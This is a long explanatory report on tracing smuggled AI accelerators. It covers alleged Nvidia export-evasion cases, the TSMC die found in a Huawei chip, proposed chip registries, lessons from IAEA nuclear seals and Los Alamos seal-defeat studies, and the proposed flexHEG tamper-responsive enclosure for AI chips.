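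Both orders work out to about $23,000 per chip, slightly below the range that other cases imply. The whole scheme involved just over 7,000 chips, or roughly 1.5 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024 and 2025. It is less clear how many reached China, because the $160 million includes failed exports and the government says it seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash across the investigation.

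Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity and paperwork. The court papers contain no sign that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Grunewald asked whether Lenovo should have checked its customer more thoroughly.

### "Adapters" for export

After Atlanta, Hsu turned to a network of warehouses around New York. The rest of this account relies largely on allegations against two other men, who both pleaded not guilty. Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owns a technology company in Brooklyn, allegedly hired workers to cover Nvidia's labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", a brand that appears not to exist. Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly helped the network try to recover goods that the government had detained.

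On 10 May 2025, agents received a tip about pallets of Nvidia hardware bound for China in a New Jersey warehouse. A representative of the logistics company that leased the warehouse told them that day that his orders listed the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets, but not their contents. Two days later, an undercover agent watched two workers cover the labels, and one of them told him it was for "export purposes". By the next day, someone had taped over the anti-tampering tape on the boxes and added labels reading "Adapter Group", according to Christopher O'Neill, the BIS agent who describes the visit in *Criminal Complaint* (2025).

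The false labels then helped investigators find related export filings. American exporters must file an electronic declaration for any shipment worth $2,500 or more, and for any that needs a licence. Agents looked up the filings of the shipping company due to receive the pallets and found "adapter group", "adapter module" and "adapter board" in declarations going back to 12 March. The filer had left the classification number blank, claimed that no licence was necessary and listed an air freight facility near Toronto's airport as the destination. The American firm named in the filings had an address in a Colorado co-working space, where nobody had heard of it.

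The agents also found a March bill of lading for 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group" going to the Hong Kong logistics company. They believe these were Nvidia chips, but the shipment had already left, so they are relying on the matching description. They could open the boxes still in New Jersey, where BIS detained about $30.3 million of hardware, including 91 baseboards with eight H200s each.

Because of the relabelling, BIS could not identify the part or model of 23 baseboards in its possession. The smugglers' own inventory may fill this gap. They believed the undercover agent had stolen the goods, so they offered him $1 million to return them and sent six people to check them first. The six carried the inventory, which Justice Department filings in Yuan's case reproduce alongside the government's count.

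| Detained by BIS | On the inspectors' list |
|---|---|
| 91 H200 baseboards | 91 H200 baseboards |
| 20 A100 baseboards and 23 unidentified baseboards | 43 A100 modules |
| 31 servers of two types | 2 whole servers and 29 motherboards |
| 14 boxes, each with 10 H200 units | 14 cards |

The totals agree in the first three rows, so the 23 unidentified boards were probably A100s, an older Nvidia accelerator. In the last row, the 14 cards match the number of boxes but not the 140 units inside them. An agent could presumably also have found out by powering them up.

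The government has documented the path of a smaller batch most fully. In May 2025 a cooperating employee of Yuan's company told investigators that Nvidia hardware was in its Virginia office. Agents followed the shipment to a New Jersey warehouse, where they found it labeled "Contactor controllers", with a packing slip for a company in Germany. After their visit, the destination on the paperwork changed to Taiwan. BIS detained the goods before the flight, and on 10 June agents opened all 26 boxes and counted 85 A100s, worth about $663,000.

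Messages quoted in the complaint against Yuan also suggest that provenance is hard to fabricate after the fact. His alleged co-conspirators discussed which company to name as the buyer of the detained goods, and worried that one candidate was a shell company that would not withstand scrutiny. They also noted that contracts and correspondence were missing. Yuan allegedly warned that some documents had the wrong dates and that any manipulation would be obvious.

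No jury has tested any of this yet. Gong and Yuan were due to stand trial in Houston on 15 June 2026. Hours after the Justice Department announced the charges, President Trump had said he would allow H200 sales to China, and lawyers for one of the two men argued that more information about Trump's deliberations with Nvidia and China might prove their client's innocence. The judge ordered prosecutors to hand over internal White House communications, and Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reported that he had postponed the trial without setting a new date. The judge withdrew the demand a few hours later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* still described the relabelling as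 an allegation and said a court had excluded key evidence in one of the five cases, without identifying which.

### A Taiwanese die in a Huawei accelerator

Investigators can use trackers and export filings to follow goods forward from the seller, or they can start from a chip found in the wrong place and work backward. The best-known example of working backward began in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, opened Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die (the piece of silicon that does the computing) made by TSMC. American export rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since September 2020.

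A teardown can identify the manufacturer because each foundry's production process gives transistors and wiring characteristic dimensions. Analysts remove the packaging, photograph the layers under an electron microscope and compare them with chips of known origin. The result is hard to dispute and does not depend on labels or invoices, but it identifies only the factory, not the customer.

TSMC could supply that part because it knows which customer sent each design. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that TSMC had stopped shipping to the company. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. The teardown and TSMC's records connected the die in Huawei's product to an order from Sophgo, but they did not show how it got from Sophgo to Huawei.

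TSMC notified the US Commerce Department, which in November 2024 ordered it to stop supplying Chinese customers with advanced chips for AI. In January 2025, BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and introduced a presumption that advanced chips at foundries fall under export controls. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more.

The teardown of one accelerator exposed the arrangement, but only after Huawei had the dies. CSIS, citing government officials, put the number of Ascend 910B dies that TSMC had made at more than two million. A teardown also gives little idea of when diversion took place or whether it is continuing. When TechInsights found TSMC dies again in late 2025, in samples of the newer Ascend 910C, Huawei could have been using up its earlier supply.

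This method is still one of the few that a state will find hard to obstruct. Huawei could refuse visitors and keep its purchase records secret, but it was selling the product, and an analyst needed only one unit. China could limit the evidence by keeping such chips for government laboratories.

Tracing a smuggled Nvidia chip back to its seller is harder. Nvidia has sold the same design to thousands of customers, so the layout of the silicon does not show which customer the chip came from. Investigators need a number unique to that chip and a record of who bought it.

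### Registers of serial numbers

Much of this record already exists in production records and invoices. If a server with a legible serial number turned up in Shenzhen, the manufacturer could name its first buyer within minutes. In the Houston case, that would have led to Hao Global and its false statements about the user. Later sales are missing unless someone reports them, and repairs will not reveal them either. Nvidia told The Wire China that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products, so the owner of a broken chip in China has little reason to send it back to the company.

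Researchers have proposed closing this gap with a chip registry. Fist and Grunewald recommended one in a 2023 working paper for the Center for a New American Security. They later proposed that owners report large transfers to BIS, which would supply the registry with data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests an international registry, in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer and each chip would carry a unique identifier.

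Unlike today's scattered records, a registry would let BIS see that a small company in Houston had acquired thousands of accelerators, even if it had spread the orders over several sellers. Inspectors could pick random serial numbers from the registry rather than from the owner's own list. Investigators could trace a chip found in China to its last registered owner, who would have to explain the loss. The registry would need to track individual accelerators, because owners move them between servers for repairs.

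All of this depends on each register entry matching the physical chip. A reseller can hide a sale by not reporting it, and the chip then stays registered to its previous owner until someone asks to see it. The register would also record any lie told at the first sale as if it were true, including Hsu's declaration that his chips were for an American user.

Someone can also hide an identifying number or put it on the wrong object. In New Jersey, government agents could not identify 23 boards because the labels had been covered. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that genuine numbers were put on the replica servers. The register will show two objects with the same number only if inspectors examine both. If they check 5 percent of all chips at random, the chance that they examine both objects in a given pair is 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400.

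A signature from a device key, or a fingerprint taken from the chip's physical variation, would tie the record to the chip more firmly than a sticker or a number that software displays. The manufacturer would have to register the key or fingerprint before the chip left the factory, since someone could swap the chip before a later registration.

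## Seals in nuclear safeguards and the Los Alamos tests

The boxes that agents found in New Jersey had anti-tampering tape that someone had covered with more tape. This tape is the simplest kind of seal. Nuclear inspectors use better seals, record each one and return to check it, so their experience is the best available guide to what seals could show about accelerators.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measure the material in a container, then seal the container. If the seal is intact when they return, often months or years later, they can rely on the old measurement instead of repeating it. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge.

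The IAEA's 2011 manual *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes a sealing system as the container, the wire or other fastening, and the seal itself. Inspectors have to examine all three, because someone could open the container elsewhere and repair it without disturbing the seal. For some containers, they also map the surface with a laser and compare the result with an earlier map, as they did in 2024 for casks of spent reactor fuel in Canada.

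The seal has to reveal an opening. It also has to be unique, or someone could replace it with another of the same type.

### Metal caps, fibre loops and electronic seals

The IAEA has used its traditional metal seal, a copper and brass capsule about the size of a coin, since the 1960s. Before a seal leaves headquarters in Vienna, staff melt solder inside it, scratch the surface and photograph the marks, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. An inspector passes a wire through the container's closure and snaps the seal's cap shut over the wire's ends. When the inspector returns, she checks the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters, where staff open it and compare the marks inside with the photograph.

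Metal seals are cheap and quick to attach, which matters to people working near radioactive material. Their main drawback is that inspectors can't fully determine on site whether a seal has been tampered with. The comparison is also slow, and the container needs a new seal each time.

Inspectors can check fibre-optic seals on site instead of sending them to Vienna. The COBRA seal replaces the wire with a loop of many plastic strands, and closing it fixes the ends of the strands in a random arrangement. The inspector shines light into the loop and immediately photographs the pattern. On later visits, she photographs it again and compares the two images while the seal stays in place. Random reflective particles in the plastic body provide a further check.

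Electronic seals record events between inspectors' visits. The IAEA's EOSS seal sends a pulse of light round a fibre loop about eight times a second and logs the date, time and duration of every opening. An inspector reads the log with a dedicated reader, or the IAEA collects it remotely. The seal authenticates and encrypts its data with secret keys, which it erases if anyone opens its housing. It is therefore tamper-evident for the container and tamper-responsive for its own electronics. A backup battery with a life of about ten years keeps enough power in reserve to erase the keys.

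The IAEA also has an adhesive seal, which deforms if someone peels it off and sticks it back on. It is the IAEA seal most similar to the tape and stickers on server boxes, and the manual limits it to temporary uses of 24 hours or less.

### How many seals, and the newest ones

Wagman's *Field verifiable passive seals* reports that the IAEA verified over 17,000 passive seals (seals without electronics) in 2021. An IAEA page from some years ago gives a total of more than 23,000 seals installed at nuclear facilities.

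Two newer types are now replacing the metal and EOSS seals. The Field Verifiable Passive Seal succeeds the metal capsule, and inspectors can check it on site with a handheld reader, as the IAEA showed at a demonstration. The Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, the newest electronic type, was in eight facilities in four countries by mid-2025, according to the IAEA, which had also finished designing a wireless version. The IAEA reports that its electronic seals and other digital monitoring equipment in the field fail less than once in a thousand uses. Reliability matters because inspectors have to investigate a failed seal as if someone had attacked it.

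### What a broken or mismatched seal proves

A broken seal shows that the loop was opened, but not who opened it, why, or whether anything left the container. A vehicle can snag the wire, or a worker can cut it by mistake. An electronic seal records when the loop opened, so inspectors can compare that time with camera footage and the operator's work records.

A seal whose pattern does not match the record is harder to explain innocently than a broken one, since accidents do not replace one seal with another. The most likely innocent cause is an error in the records, such as a photograph filed under the wrong number. The underwater bolts that the IAEA uses on some spent fuel let inspectors tell a broken genuine seal from a substitute. Removing a bolt snaps one part of it, but a reading device can still identify its random pattern of metal discs.

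Either way, the inspectors can no longer rely on their old measurement and have to measure the material again, if they can still reach it. Where material is hard to reach, the IAEA often covers a possible diversion route with two devices that don't share a weakness, such as a seal and a camera, so that inspectors don't have to repeat the measurement if one fails.

Sometimes a seal is removed openly, and nobody needs to examine it. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* recounts how Iran notified the IAEA in 2005, removed seals and resumed uranium conversion. The agency's Board of Governors held an emergency meeting within days, and in September it found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement. Iran removed more seals at the Natanz enrichment plant in January 2006, and the following month the board referred the case to the UN Security Council. Removing the seals mattered because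 Iran had agreed to leave them in place and because the board could respond.

Seals also depend on access. In February 2026 inspectors stopped all field verification in Iran, according to the IAEA (2026). The agency had warned Iran in January that without declarations and access it would be unable to conclude that no declared material had been diverted, according to an IAEA (2026) report to its board. Inspectors must visit a metal seal to learn anything from it. An electronic seal could keep reporting remotely, but only while the host leaves it connected.

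### The Los Alamos results

An intact seal is good evidence only if it is hard to open and close again unnoticed. The Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, spent years testing whether seals met this condition. The physicist Roger Johnston led the team from 1992. The team counted a seal as defeated only if someone could open it and then reseal the container, with the original seal or a counterfeit, without detection.

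The team defeated every seal it examined. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) covered the first 94 types, and the more thorough *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) brought the total to 198. By the time of *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006), the team had studied 244 designs intensively and several hundred others in less detail. About half of the 244 protected something very important, and 46 were in use for nuclear safeguards somewhere in the world.

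| Result for the 244 designs | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out an attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies, first attack on a design | $78 | $5 |
| Tools and supplies, each later attack on it | 62 cents | 5 cents |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of seals took much longer than the rest. Even so, one person working alone could defeat any of them within about half an hour. These times are for people who had practised, and becoming proficient often took much longer than devising the attack. The team found no seal that needed sophisticated methods, although the laboratory had plenty of advanced equipment.

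Price was a poor predictor of how long a seal took to defeat. The most expensive seals cost about 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but on average each extra dollar added 0.3 seconds to the defeat time. Los Alamos National Laboratory had put the gain at under a second per dollar when it announced an earlier round of tests. Johnston also found that expensive electronic seals were not substantially better than cheap mechanical ones. Electronic seals have more parts to attack, and inspectors tend to believe the electronic reader even when the seal is visibly damaged.

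### How far to trust these results

The Los Alamos team chose the seals, devised the attacks and, in most cases, judged whether an inspector would have noticed. Johnston and Garcia acknowledge this problem in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*. Customers who commissioned such studies usually settled for a demonstration and rarely paid for blind tests, in which inspectors examine a mix of attacked and untouched seals without knowing which are which.

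The team tried to make up for this by grading each defeat according to the inspection it would survive:

1. The usual or recommended inspection.
2. An unusually careful look at the outside of the seal.
3. A careful look at the inside as well, after opening the seal.
4. Laboratory forensics.

About 15 percent of the 289 defeats, which covered 198 seal designs, fell into the last grade, meaning that the team knew of no method or technology that would detect them. Some deeper examination would detect the rest. IAEA staff open the agency's metal seals and compare them with a photograph, which is roughly the third kind of inspection. The times in the table don't show how many attacks would get past that inspection.

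Two small experiments tested how well people detect tampering and forgery. At a conference on security seals in California, 72 specialists in tamper detection did no better than chance at picking out food and drug packages that an undergraduate on the team had quickly tampered with. In the other experiment, volunteers compared impressions of ancient-style clay seals, some of them forged, and were wrong nearly a third of the time. They also called too many genuine impressions fake, though they knew that forgeries were a small minority. Neither experiment involved trained inspectors checking a familiar seal against a record, as IAEA inspectors normally do.

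The results are also old. The 46 safeguards seals include those used in national programmes as well as by the IAEA, which has since begun to replace both its main metal seal and its main electronic one. According to the IAEA's manual, an independent organisation assesses every seal system for weaknesses before the agency relies on it. The Los Alamos work is therefore better evidence that an untested seal is likely to be weak than about any particular seal now in service.

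### What better inspection could add

Johnston did not conclude that seals are useless. In Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, he had already argued that better seals, or better use of existing ones, could remove much of the weakness, and that sophisticated technology alone would not. About 60 percent of the attacks in the 2006 results had simple and cheap countermeasures, and another 30 percent had more complicated ones. Most of these were changes in how people install and check seals, and the team's recommendations follow from that:

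- Give each inspector an untouched seal of the same type to compare with the one on the container. Most inspectors had none.
- Control used seals as carefully as new ones.
- Train inspectors in the particular weaknesses of the seal they use, so that they look for signs of the likeliest attacks.
- Have the inspector look at the seal itself, even if an electronic reader has approved it.
- Have outsiders try to defeat the whole system, and treat an assessment that finds no weaknesses as worthless.

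Johnston and Garcia wrote that a seal is no better than its "use protocol", which covers everything from buying it to disposing of it. A modest seal used carefully can outperform a sophisticated one used badly. But careful use takes extensive training, which few organisations wanted to pay for, even in high-security settings.

The team also proposed an "anti-evidence" seal, which stores a secret known only to the inspecting side and erases it as soon as someone opens the container. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of an opening until an inspector arrives, which gives an attacker time to hide or replace that evidence. With an anti-evidence seal, the inspector looks for the secret, and an attacker who has opened the container has nothing left to copy. If the secret is two bytes long, a guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right. The inspector can also report the secret to headquarters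 to prove that she checked the seal. The team built a working electronic prototype from less than $8 of parts, but the claims about the seal's strength come from its inventors.

Since then, the IAEA has moved towards checking seals on site and using electronics that erase their own keys. These changes show that the agency took the weaknesses seriously, but not how many tampered seals its inspectors would catch. With so few blind tests, it is hard to estimate how much training helps.

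A more suspicious inspector catches more tampering but also wrongly flags more untouched seals. Suppose someone has tampered with 20 of 2,000 seals, and the inspector catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. She flags 18 tampered seals and 99 untouched ones, so only about 15 percent of her alarms are real. Johnston and Garcia consider a false accusation about as undesirable as a miss for most uses. An export officer who has to confront a foreign company, and perhaps its government, over each alarm would probably agree.

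### Evidence and response in FIPS 140

In computer security, the US standard FIPS 140 ranks the physical protection of cryptographic modules, the chips and boxes that hold and use secret keys. The current version, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. The testing company atsec (2019) summarises them, and AMD's *Physical Security* explains them for chip designers.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
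| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | Tamper evidence and an opaque cover or enclosure |
| 3 | Detection and response when someone opens a cover or door; a strong enclosure or coating; any tamper-evident seals must be numbered or otherwise identifiable |
| 4 | Detection and response across the whole enclosure; protection against deliberately induced faults |

The important change from Level 2 to Level 3 is that the module responds to tampering, usually by erasing its secrets at once. Seals are still used at the higher levels, but the protection no longer depends on an inspector's visit. Researchers have proposed accelerator enclosures that erase keys in the same way.

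A FIPS level rates how well a module protects its secrets. It does not restrict the module's location, so the owner of a Level 4 module can take it to another country without violating the standard. A certificate for the small module that holds an accelerator's keys does not cover the server around it.

### Sealing accelerators

No export-control programme made public so far seals accelerators. Manufacturers put tamper-evident tape on their packaging, but BIS relies on licences, paperwork and visits. Experience with nuclear safeguards gives several reasons why a government would find it hard to add seals, and suggests one place where they might help.

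Nuclear seals work best on containers that stay shut. A cask of spent fuel can sit untouched for decades, but technicians have to open servers to replace failed memory, fans, power supplies and accelerators. A site with 100,000 accelerators, at eight per server, has 12,500 servers. If one server in ten needed opening each year, technicians would break about 24 seals a week. Someone trustworthy would have to witness each repair or check the server afterwards, because otherwise a smuggler could remove an accelerator and claim the seal was broken for a repair.

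An intact seal on a server case shows that nobody has opened the case since the last visit, but it confirms that the right accelerators are inside only if somebody identified them before closing it. The IAEA does this for nuclear material by measuring it. For servers, the natural place to do it is the factory, where the maker already records which chips go into which machine. Every later swap during a repair would need another entry in that record. Server cases also need large openings for cooling air, so they make worse containers than a welded cask.

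Checking one seal per server once a year at that site would take about three-quarters as many checks as the IAEA made on passive seals worldwide in 2021. Random sampling would greatly reduce the work, as it does for inspections without seals. The IAEA also has far more equipment than any export-control agency. In June 2025, its safeguards department had about 55,600 registered items, which had cost over €259 million, several times BIS's 2024 enforcement budget.

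The laser curtain, which the IAEA uses in some stores instead of sealing each cask, might be a better model for a hall full of servers. It detects anyone who enters a defined area, and by the end of 2024 the IAEA had installed it at five facilities in four countries. Technicians enter a working datacenter every day, however, so a laser curtain would produce constant alarms, and inspectors would need cameras or records of each piece of equipment that leaves.

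The most serious difficulty is that the operator may be the suspect. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, distinguish a company or government guarding its property in its own building from an inspector monitoring a treaty. Under a treaty, the inspected country owns both the building and the goods, the inspectors are absent most of the time, and the country can use national resources in an attack. Sometimes inspectors may only watch while the host's staff attach or remove the seals, and Johnston and colleagues found that few seals take into account the possibility of a dishonest installer.

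An accelerator inspector would have the same disadvantages and no treaty giving her a right to return. The Los Alamos attacks were cheap enough for an ordinary smuggler. A government could also buy samples of a seal, practise on them for months and choose when to let the inspector in. In the same paper, the Los Alamos team warns against treating radio tags and similar inventory devices as security. These help an honest owner count equipment, but the team found them easy to counterfeit or move to another object. Many datacenters track their servers with such tags.

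Seals are better suited to servers that are still in their boxes. Nobody needs to repair a boxed server, its accelerators cannot sign messages without power, and an inspector in a warehouse can seldom switch it on. The alleged fraud in the Supermicro case took place there, with serial-number stickers moved onto replicas. If the factory had closed each box with a seal bearing a random pattern and kept a photograph, an inspector with a reader could have compared the seal with the photograph, and a transferred sticker would not have been enough to deceive her. She would have needed to get the photographs from someone the defendants could not influence. Insiders as senior as those accused in that case might have been able to obtain genuine seals as well as packaging.

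## A proposed sealed enclosure for AI chips

A seal on a server box is useful only once an inspector looks at it, whereas an enclosure around the accelerator could react to tampering immediately and stay closed while the chip works. The most detailed plan for one is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* for ARIA, a British government research funder. The plan is mainly meant for treaties under which rival governments would want to check each other's AI training without seeing the details. The same hardware could also sign reports of a chip's location or stop the chip from running outside an approved area, which would make a smuggled accelerator much less useful.

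The idea came from co-author David "davidad" Dalrymple. His original version applied agreed rules automatically on each chip, so no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) also required that the hardware give nobody a covert way to watch its owner. Petrie and colleagues concluded that key parts of his design were probably infeasible at first, because nobody could justify so much trust in hardware that had not yet been widely used. Early devices would need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a register of owners and locations.

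### Inside the enclosure

Each sealed enclosure would hold an accelerator, its memory and a much smaller chip called the guarantee processor. Ideally, all data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through the guarantee processor, which could record it, encrypt it and sign statements about it with a device key.

Suppose a developer wants to prove that it trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation. Each guarantee processor counts its accelerator's operations and attaches the count to any result it sends to another accelerator. The receiving processor adds the count to its own log, listing each source separately to avoid counting the same work twice. At the end, the developer can show a signed statement that the total is below the limit and keep everything else private.

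The guarantee processor could also block work that breaks a rule. For example, it could disable the accelerator unless the owner installs an authorised update every three months. A regulator could use this to cut off chips that had gone missing. However, the updates can arrive without an internet connection, so a front company might keep collecting them for chips it had already passed on. For this reason, the regulator would also want evidence of the chips' location.

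Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe several ways to detect tampering. In one, a conducting track runs through the walls of the enclosure, and a circuit measures its electrical properties, which change if someone breaks through. Another uses radio, as in *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), which describes a transmitter and receiver that measure a "fingerprint" of the radio signals inside a computer's case and raise an alarm when it changes a lot. Other sensors can watch for unusual temperatures, voltages, radiation or laser light. A battery keeps all the sensors running when the main power is off.

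The original radio design assumed that attackers could not predict how their interference would affect the signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) questions this assumption because a determined attacker might replicate or simulate the enclosure and study it first, which a state could certainly afford to do.

When the sensors detect interference, a dedicated circuit erases the secrets on both chips, including the device key, so the accelerator can no longer sign anything. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

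A chip without its key might still compute, so the proposal also includes an optional step that permanently disables the chip. An electrical surge could do this, and manufacturers could add the necessary parts to finished accelerators. Microscopic fuses spread through the chip would also work, but the chip's designer would have to include them from the start. A reactive layer that burns the chip is a more experimental option.

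### Catching cheats or stopping them

How strong the enclosure must be depends on its purpose. Petrie and Aarne distinguish verification, in which an owner proves what its chips have done, from enforcement, in which the hardware prevents forbidden uses. They argue that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed.

Suppose a datacenter has 10,000 accelerators and its owner has secretly opened 2,000 of the enclosures. An inspector examines 100 at random and recognises only one opened enclosure in four. Each enclosure she examines has a 5 percent chance of exposing the owner, so the chance that she recognises at least one opened enclosure is 99.4 percent. If the owner had opened only 20, that chance would fall to about 5 percent, but 20 accelerators are of little use for training a large model. Meta used 16,000 H100s for its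 largest Llama 3 model, and DeepSeek used 2,048 of the slower H800s for its V3 model.

This argument fails if the owner can open enclosures without leaving a trace the inspector can find. Petrie and Aarne would therefore supplement random inspections with intelligence work and whistleblower rewards. The argument also fails when an attacker needs only one device, as may be the case for someone stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

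Enforcement is much more demanding, because a government that has openly abandoned an agreement doesn't care whether an inspector finds a broken enclosure. Each unit must therefore disable its own accelerator before anyone can bypass the rules. The government can assign thousands of specialists to defeating the enclosures, and once they have a reliable method they can repeat it across the whole fleet. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, although nobody knows what it would cost per device. In early 2025 they counted only four products with the highest FIPS 140 rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines.

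Diversion involves both an opponent who expects inspection and one who does not. A datacenter operator in Malaysia who expects inspectors has to hide any opened enclosure and explain any missing accelerator. The buyer in China who receives that accelerator expects no inspection, so tamper evidence on it is useless. Only a chip that would not run would cause the buyer trouble. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governance hardware should aim for the kind of tamper evidence the IAEA relies on rather than try to be absolutely tamper-proof. This is a reasonable standard for a treaty partner who admits inspectors, but it would do much less against smuggling.

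### New chips or old ones

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to give accelerators these abilities:

| Approach | Time to deploy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Build it into the chip or its circuit board | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Needs the chip designer's help and cannot reach existing chips |
| Add parts to finished accelerators | 2 to 4 years, if integration is easy | Easier to separate from the accelerator |
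| Change the firmware | 2 to 4 years, if integration is easy | Relies on whatever protection the chip already has |
| Run checking software on the server | Relatively fast | The owner can simply run other software |

The estimate for new chips includes one to four years for the redesign, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older generation to lose its importance in frontier AI. Petrie and Aarne favour the network interface controller for retrofitting finished machines. It connects a server's accelerators to the rest of the datacenter and already sits on a main data path, and Amazon has replaced Nvidia's version with its own in some systems.

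Cooling is a serious obstacle to any tight enclosure. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which must pass through the protective boundary. A boundary between the chip and its cooling plate must be very thin and conduct heat well. One that also surrounds the cooling plate needs openings for air or liquid. Security equipment already on sale has the same problem on a smaller scale. Entrust's *Physical security of the nShield Connect* describes a tamper-responsive box with baffles behind its vents, but only the module inside it was certified under FIPS 140. For liquid-cooled accelerators, Petrie and Aarne suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

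Large enclosures are less attractive because they would have to be opened for repairs more often. Meta's Llama 3 training run suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, and 78 percent of the unexpected ones were attributed to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. If 5 percent of accelerators failed each year, an enclosure with eight of them would have about a one in three chance of at least one failure in a year, and a rack of 72 would almost certainly have one. But larger enclosures are quicker to design, because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip.

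One solution is to include spare accelerators so that a closed rack can keep working after a few failures. This suits Nvidia's 72-chip racks better than the grid networks that connect Google's chips, where a single failed chip disrupts the routing. If technicians have to open an enclosure, somebody must supervise the repair, as with a sealed server.

Petrie and Aarne guess that datacenter operators would tolerate an extra cost of 1 to 2 percent in typical cases ($10 million to $20 million for a $1 billion datacenter), 5 percent ($50 million) if regulations required it, and 20 percent ($200 million) with high-level support. These are target budgets, since nobody has priced a finished design. Petrie and Aarne also estimate that, on an H100, encrypting all traffic on the fast links between accelerators would take computing power equal to about 3 percent of the chip's, and encrypting all memory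 traffic about 11 percent. Keeping the memory inside the enclosure would avoid the need to encrypt memory traffic.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated an earlier version of flexHEG and its alternatives:

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time to design and implement |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident chips | High | 1 to 5 years |
| Tamper-proof chips, which destroy their own capabilities | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
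| flexHEG | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

"High" means that Scher and Thiergart knew of no major technological hurdle, and "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably make the necessary innovations in a year. The ratings also assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call these assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of their estimates. The ratings still support the main distinction in the flexHEG reports, since Scher and Thiergart also judged it easier to make tampering visible than to make the chip respond to it.

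### What engineers have built

As of late 2026, no published prototype combines an accelerator, a guarantee processor and a tamper-responsive enclosure that survives a serious attack. In April 2026 Ansari put flexHEG in the category "requires R&D", for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. But engineers have built some of the pieces.

Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of an accelerator's power use. The measurements are hard to falsify without physical changes and can help check what an owner says its chips are doing. The radio sensing method also has a prototype, but when they wrote, its detection tests had used only metallic probes. The start-up TamperSec develops enclosures for AI hardware. In a hiring notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that the company's product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to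 a chip, but the notice includes no test results.

One experiment tested the last step, permanent destruction. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a hardware developer's talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference in August 2025, described eight tests of explosives on graphics processors. Four destroyed the chip. In the others it came loose, survived or suffered unclear damage. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Good Forever Foundation paid for the work, and licensed specialists handled the explosives under permits. The talk called the method ready for immediate use but listed a certified container, safe for transport and for use without a licence, as future work. A datacenter could hardly install the method until that container exists. The tests also did not cover the sensors that would have to trigger the explosives.

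Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. That date now looks unrealistic, because even their faster route would have taken until 2027 to 2029 if work had started when they published. They put the cost of a major independent effort at $10 million to $100 million. The enclosure would need two to ten person-years of work, and a new guarantee processor would need ten to forty. In an essay published by the think tank IFP, Nora Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year public programme costing about $30 million, ending with a mature prototype for industry to develop further.

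They argue that companies will not build the technology in time by themselves, since none has the right mix of skills, money and incentives. Customers do want part of it. For example, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that protect AI models even during a physical attack on the hardware. But companies buy such protection to keep thieves out of their own machines. An enclosure meant to prevent diversion has to resist tampering by the owner, who has possession of the chip, and few customers will ask for that.

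### False alarms

False alarms are expensive if they cause an enclosure to destroy its accelerator. If one enclosure in a thousand raised a false alarm each year, a site with 100,000 accelerators would lose 100 of them a year, worth $2.5 million to $5 million at $25,000 to $50,000 per chip.

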